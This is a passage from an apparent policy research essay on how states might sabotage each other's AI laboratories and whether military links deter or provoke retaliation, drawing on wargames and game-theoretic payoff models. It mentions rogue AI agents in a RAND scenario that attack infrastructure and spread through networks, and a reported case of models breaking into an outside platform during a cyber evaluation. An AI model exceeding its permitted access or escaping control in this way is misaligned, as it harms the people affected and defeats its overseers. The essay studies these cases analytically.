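The most serious objection to applying these experiments to AI sabotage is that researchers tell respondents what broke, how many people died and usually who might be responsible. A government whose shared data center has just gone offline may know none of this. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, attacking a military-linked laboratory was dangerous because it raised the victim's estimate of the chance that a war was about to start. A scenario that describes an isolated attack removes most of that danger.

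The attribution experiments partly address the objection, because respondents must choose under a stated degree of doubt. But telling respondents there is a 70 percent chance that China was responsible doesn't tell them why China did it. A more realistic experiment would vary the stated chance that the sabotage was preparation for an invasion.

An unplanned result from the railway experiment suggests that missing information could increase support for retaliation. The control group, which had seen no news report, scored 3.33 on support for retaliation, slightly higher than people who had watched the deadly cyberattack. The researchers suspected that these respondents had imagined something terrible, and a follow-up with 737 people confirmed that people assumed many deaths when the question didn't describe the attack. Officials have better information than survey respondents, but on the first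 night of a crisis they may also have to guess at missing details, and a laboratory's military role gives them reason to assume something alarming.

Delay may reduce pressure to retaliate for attacks on commercial systems. After the NotPetya and Viasat attacks, most of the emergency was over before the United States publicly blamed Russia. Hedgecock and Sukin found that such timing influences support for retaliation. However, a defense ministry that has lost its surveillance during a standoff may have to act long before anyone could poll the public.

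Surveys are also short, and respondents face no consequences for their answers. *Wargames as Data* (2023) points out that respondents may not weigh the downsides of their choices and tend to report their ideals instead of what they would do. A respondent who approves an air strike never has to face the rival's response, as players in group crisis games do. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran one such game with 580 players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023).

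## Crisis games and models of sabotage between AI powers

Unlike a survey, a crisis game makes people agree on a plan with others and defend it. Players in the game by Schneider and colleagues spent about three hours acting as cabinets of an invented country, but they never faced a rival's response because the game had no opposing team and no umpire to announce what happened next.

Several other games involve cyberattacks or AI. They help show which responses people consider and what they want to know before responding. They can't isolate the effect of a target's military role, because none of them used a military-linked target in some runs and a commercial one in others.

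### Breaking into nuclear command

To test whether cyber weapons make nuclear war more likely, Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned 115 teams of four to six people to four groups. Some teams learned that they could break into the enemy's nuclear command system, some that the enemy could break into theirs, some both, and some neither. In the game, an intrusion would probably succeed, stop nuclear launches for an unknown time, and be fairly covert. The wording was nearly identical for both sides' access, so players had as much reason to fear the enemy's access as to trust their own.

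Each team then faced two crises. In the first, a nuclear-armed neighbor took over a disputed region. In the second, the neighbor invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Attacked nuclear command, first crisis | Attacked nuclear command, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
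| Access and a vulnerability | 38% | About half as many | 92% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | No access provided | No access provided | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | No access provided | No access provided | 0% |

The teams with access took more risks than the vulnerable teams, which were cautious. Many scholars had expected the vulnerable teams to be the most dangerous because of what Acton called crisis instability. In the second crisis, 43 teams planned to disable the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on the command system. Of those 39, 19 combined it with attacks by other means, such as air strikes. Over 30 percent of the teams without access also planned such a cyberattack.

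The nuclear percentages come from few teams. If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 29 teams, so 21 percent is about six teams.

A state that has broken into a rival's AI laboratory could easily make the same mistake. Many players chose the cyberattack because they considered it less escalatory than their other options, partly because it was covert. Their target was the enemy's nuclear command system, which is about as sensitive as a military target can be. If that didn't deter them, a laboratory's contract to search drone footage might not deter a real saboteur either.

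The evidence about victims is weaker. The vulnerable teams knew that the enemy could break in, but nobody told them that it had. Their caution shows how people act when they know they are vulnerable, and they might have behaved very differently after an actual attack. Some of their precautions were also dangerous. One team authorized lower-level commanders to launch nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the enemy. If the enemy had missed the message or not believed it, it could have started a nuclear war with a cyberattack it considered mild.

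*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* adds that the risk depends on a network's design. Highly centralized command or information-processing nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while entanglement and complexity make inadvertent escalation more likely. A shared data center could pose both risks if a defense ministry ran all its important operations through it.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organization in Washington, came closer to varying the military role of AI. Its paper *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomized crisis games from 2023 in which a rival's level of AI integration had no observable effect on players' strategy. This result is mildly reassuring about military AI in general, but the players faced a rival whose AI had not been sabotaged.

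### An attack without a known culprit

RAND's exercises on advanced AI focus more on uncertainty about the attacker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The runs had 50 participants in total, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. They played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and each run lasted two hours.

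The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer networks around the world.

Before they knew this, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

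- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks.

The United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for China's help with a rogue AI. The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better protecting military communications and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Fear of further attacks pushed them toward more aggressive responses.

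The rogue AI is a more plausible suspect now than when RAND wrote the scenario. CSIS's *Red Kraken* recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models undergoing a cyber evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers. If something similar happened at a military-linked laboratory during a standoff over Taiwan, officials might blame China for an attack that no government had ordered.

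Robot Insurgency gives little direct evidence about how a target's military role affects escalation. The targets were mostly civilian systems, and the players still considered a Chinese attack on them an act of war. The 26 deaths on American soil probably mattered more than what any of the damaged systems did for the armed forces, which is consistent with the American reactions to Al Asad and Al Udeid. Smith and colleagues also summarize discussions without counting votes, so it isn't clear how many players would have used force against China, or what kind.

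In six runs of another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, American players weighed acquiring or disrupting a Chinese AI model. That decision is closer to the one a saboteur would face, but the runs are evidence only of which options players considered, and discussing an attack in a game is very different from ordering one.

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of such simulations, and the handful of published write-ups may also not be typical of them.

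### Congress against an AI agent

On July 21, 2026, CSIS ran an exercise in which members of two U.S. House committees played the American government. Their opponent, Red Kraken, was an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In the game's 2027 scenario, China had effectively quarantined Taiwan, and American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks the armed forces would need to mobilize.

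Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, including ports, railways and logistics software. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. Over three moves, the agent responded to what the Americans left exposed:

1. The Americans spread their defenses widely, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days.
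2. The Americans protected the main transport hubs. The agent attacked the ports again, along with the commercial software and IT services that shippers and government customers share.
3. The Americans still had too much to defend. The agent went after AI-enabled logistics software and corrupted the data that people used to schedule cargo.

The agent chose commercial companies because the armed forces depended on them. An attacker that reasons this way won't spare a company for being private, and the company's military customers make it a more attractive target.

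The last move was also the closest any of these games came to sabotaging an AI system with a military use. Corrupted data can keep misleading an army after the intruder has left, much as a tampered model would. CSIS points out that even a short disruption could leave leaders unsure whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already starting one. But the American players could only allocate defenses, not retaliate, so the game provides no evidence on whether the attack on logistics would have led to the use of force.

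CSIS concludes that the exercise demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. One game can't demonstrate that, since nobody compared the agent's choices with those of Chinese officials in the same situation. The agent's past operations are also a biased guide, because they date from years when China and the United States were not at war.

### Games in which rivals sabotage AI projects

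In two less formal tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, according to MIRI. Both projects slowed but continued. MIRI's writer had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development.

This is an anecdote, and the writer admits that the sample is limited. The remark does not include the number of runs or players, or whether the projects did military work. The game's rules or umpire may also have decided how much damage sabotage did, in which case the projects' survival reflects the designers' expectations.

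Other accounts of similar games report more escalation. In one board game about AI, described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying its system. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites a war game in which the runners-up in a race to superintelligence regularly enter direct military conflict. The two sources may describe the same game, so they shouldn't count as independent findings.

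The accounts are compatible if players start with covert sabotage and turn to force when it fails to stop the leader. MAIM's critics fear that sequence, and it is roughly what happened to Iran's nuclear program. However, nobody has published enough detail about these games to show how often players escalate this way.

### What scripts and volunteers can show

| Game | Runs | Players | What they knew | Did the target's military role vary? |
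|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | 115 teams | 580 people, mostly American | Whether each side could break into the other's nuclear command | No, it was always nuclear command |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 officials and analysts | 26 deaths, with no culprit until the second round | No |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | Participants in the American role | A Chinese model they might acquire or disrupt | No |
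| Red Kraken | 1 | Members of Congress against an AI agent | China was preparing attacks on transport networks | No |
| MIRI's two exercises | No count given | No details given | No details given | No sign that it did |

A scenario's assumptions determine much of a game's outcome. Robot Insurgency specified that people would die and that the government would identify the culprit within a week. After the Viasat attack, the United States took 75 days to publicly blame Russia. A game in which nobody died and the culprit stayed unknown for two months might have produced much milder advice.

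Volunteers also know that the war isn't real, which may make them bolder than real leaders, though they may instead be more cautious because colleagues are watching. RAND chose many of its participants for their interest in AI, so they may have taken an attack involving AI more seriously than an ordinary cabinet would. Including experienced officials makes a game more realistic but doesn't remove either problem.

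Because the game by Schneider and colleagues used random assignment, anything unrealistic about it was equally unrealistic for all four groups. The difference between teams with access to the enemy's command system and teams without it therefore deserves more trust than any single percentage. The game's 21 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a real government with such access would use nuclear weapons.

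The largest gap is in evidence about how China would make decisions. Americans made up 71 percent of the players in that game, RAND's players took American roles, and software played Beijing in Red Kraken.

### Why sabotage can be the rational choice

A mathematical model avoids the problem of unrepresentative players but requires assumptions about what each government wants. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do well by cooperating but each does better by betraying the other. In this game, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

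A small payoff table shows how this happens. The numbers are illustrative and are not Root's. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| **A sabotages** | 12, 2 | 5, 5 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by sabotaging and 10 by holding back. If B sabotages, A gets 5 by sabotaging and 2 by holding back. Sabotage is therefore A's better choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 5, although each would have got 10 if both had held back. Game theorists call this outcome an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

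Root finds that repeated play makes the rivalry worse, which is surprising, because repetition is the usual cure for a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side holds back until the other sabotages it, and then sabotages in every later round. If *d* is the chance that there will be another round, holding back is worthwhile when

10 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 12 + 5*d* / (1 − *d*)

which works out to *d* ≥ 2/7, or about 29 percent. A state that sabotages gains 2 units now but loses 5 in every later round, so even a modest chance of meeting again is enough to restrain it.

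That calculation assumes that the victim notices. If the chance of another round is always 50 percent, there will be one more round on average, so a saboteur whose victim notices loses 5 units later. Sabotage still leaves the saboteur better off if the victim has less than a 40 percent chance of noticing, because the expected loss is then below 2 units.

The prospect of decisive weapons weakens restraint further. Root calls such weapons "wonder weapons", meaning destabilizing weapons that a breakthrough in AGI might produce. If there is an 80 percent chance in each round that one side will obtain a weapon that ends the contest, the chance of another round is only 20 percent, below the 29 percent needed for restraint. The chance of getting the weapon also adds to the gain from sabotage. If the weapon is worth 100 units and sabotage raises the saboteur's chance of getting it by 10 percentage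 points, that gain rises from 2 units to 12.

A state may also strike preemptively because it fears an attack. Suppose it gets 10 units if peace holds, 6 for certain if it strikes first, and 2 if it waits and its rival attacks. It should then strike first if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to attack. Two governments that both prefer peace could still attack each other because each fears that the other will go first.

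Root reaches a more hopeful conclusion in the final version, which includes the cumulative risks of misuse, of AI systems that don't do what their makers intend, and of dangerous AI spreading to more actors. These risks harm both countries, and Root finds that they could create conditions for cooperation to limit the spread.

### Adding the cost of retaliation

A saboteur also has to consider whether its victim will hit back. In nuclear strategy this is the main restraint on a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses it as a formula for *V*, the least that a successful first strike must be worth before a state would launch one:

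*V* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

Here *p* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of the strike itself. With illustrative values of 1 for *I* and 100 for *D*, disarming the enemy must be worth about 12 units to justify a strike that is 90 percent likely to work, and 102 units to justify one that is 50 percent likely to work.

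The paper argues that a race to AGI lacks this restraint. A state that waits doesn't stop its rival from causing a catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision to deploy its own system. But the restraint returns when a state considers sabotaging another country's laboratory, because the victim still has its armed forces and can retaliate.

The following extension, which is not part of Root's model, adds that restraint to the payoff table above. Its numbers are again illustrative. Suppose forceful retaliation would reduce the saboteur's payoff by 10 units, and the victim is more likely to retaliate if the laboratory does important military work.

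| Target | Chance of forceful retaliation | Expected cost | Sabotaging a rival that holds back (holding back pays 10) | Sabotaging a rival that sabotages (holding back pays 2) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial laboratory | 10% | 1 | 11 | 4 | Sabotage |
| Laboratory with minor military work | 25% | 2.5 | 9.5 | 2.5 | Do what the rival does |
| Laboratory that supports targeting | 40% | 4 | 8 | 1 | Hold back |

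Sabotage is no longer worthwhile against a peaceful rival once the chance of retaliation exceeds 20 percent. Above 30 percent, it isn't worthwhile even against a rival that is already carrying out sabotage.

Between those two figures, each state wants to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. This is a trust dilemma, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that some researchers think it describes the whole AI race better than the prisoner's dilemma does. Reassurance could work in this range, but in the case of the commercial laboratory, each state would sabotage even a rival it fully trusted to hold back.

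On these numbers, a military contract protects a laboratory only from saboteurs that know about it. A saboteur that mistook the targeting laboratory for a commercial one would expect 11 units from attacking a peaceful rival, when the true figure was 8. It would attack and face four times the chance of retaliation it had planned for.

The protection also fails when the stakes are highest. MAIM's supporters expect sabotage when it could help decide who gets a decisive weapon. If the saboteur's gain in that case were 12 units instead of 2, a 40 percent chance of retaliation would deter it only if retaliation did it more than 30 units of harm.

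The 40 percent is also a guess, and no game has measured it. If deaths matter more than contracts, as the players in Robot Insurgency seemed to feel, a cyberattack on the targeting laboratory that killed nobody might carry only the 10 percent risk in the first row. Sabotage would then be worth the risk there too.

Even if a laboratory's military role deters sabotage, it might not make war less likely, because the remaining attacks could be more likely to provoke retaliation. In a hypothetical example, a state has 100 opportunities to sabotage a commercial laboratory and takes them all, and the victim retaliates with force 10 times. If the laboratory supports military targeting, the victim instead retaliates after 40% of attacks. Deterring 80 of the 100 attacks would reduce the cases of retaliation to 8, but deterring only 70 would increase them to 12. At these rates, the military role must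 deter more than 75 attacks to make retaliation less frequent.
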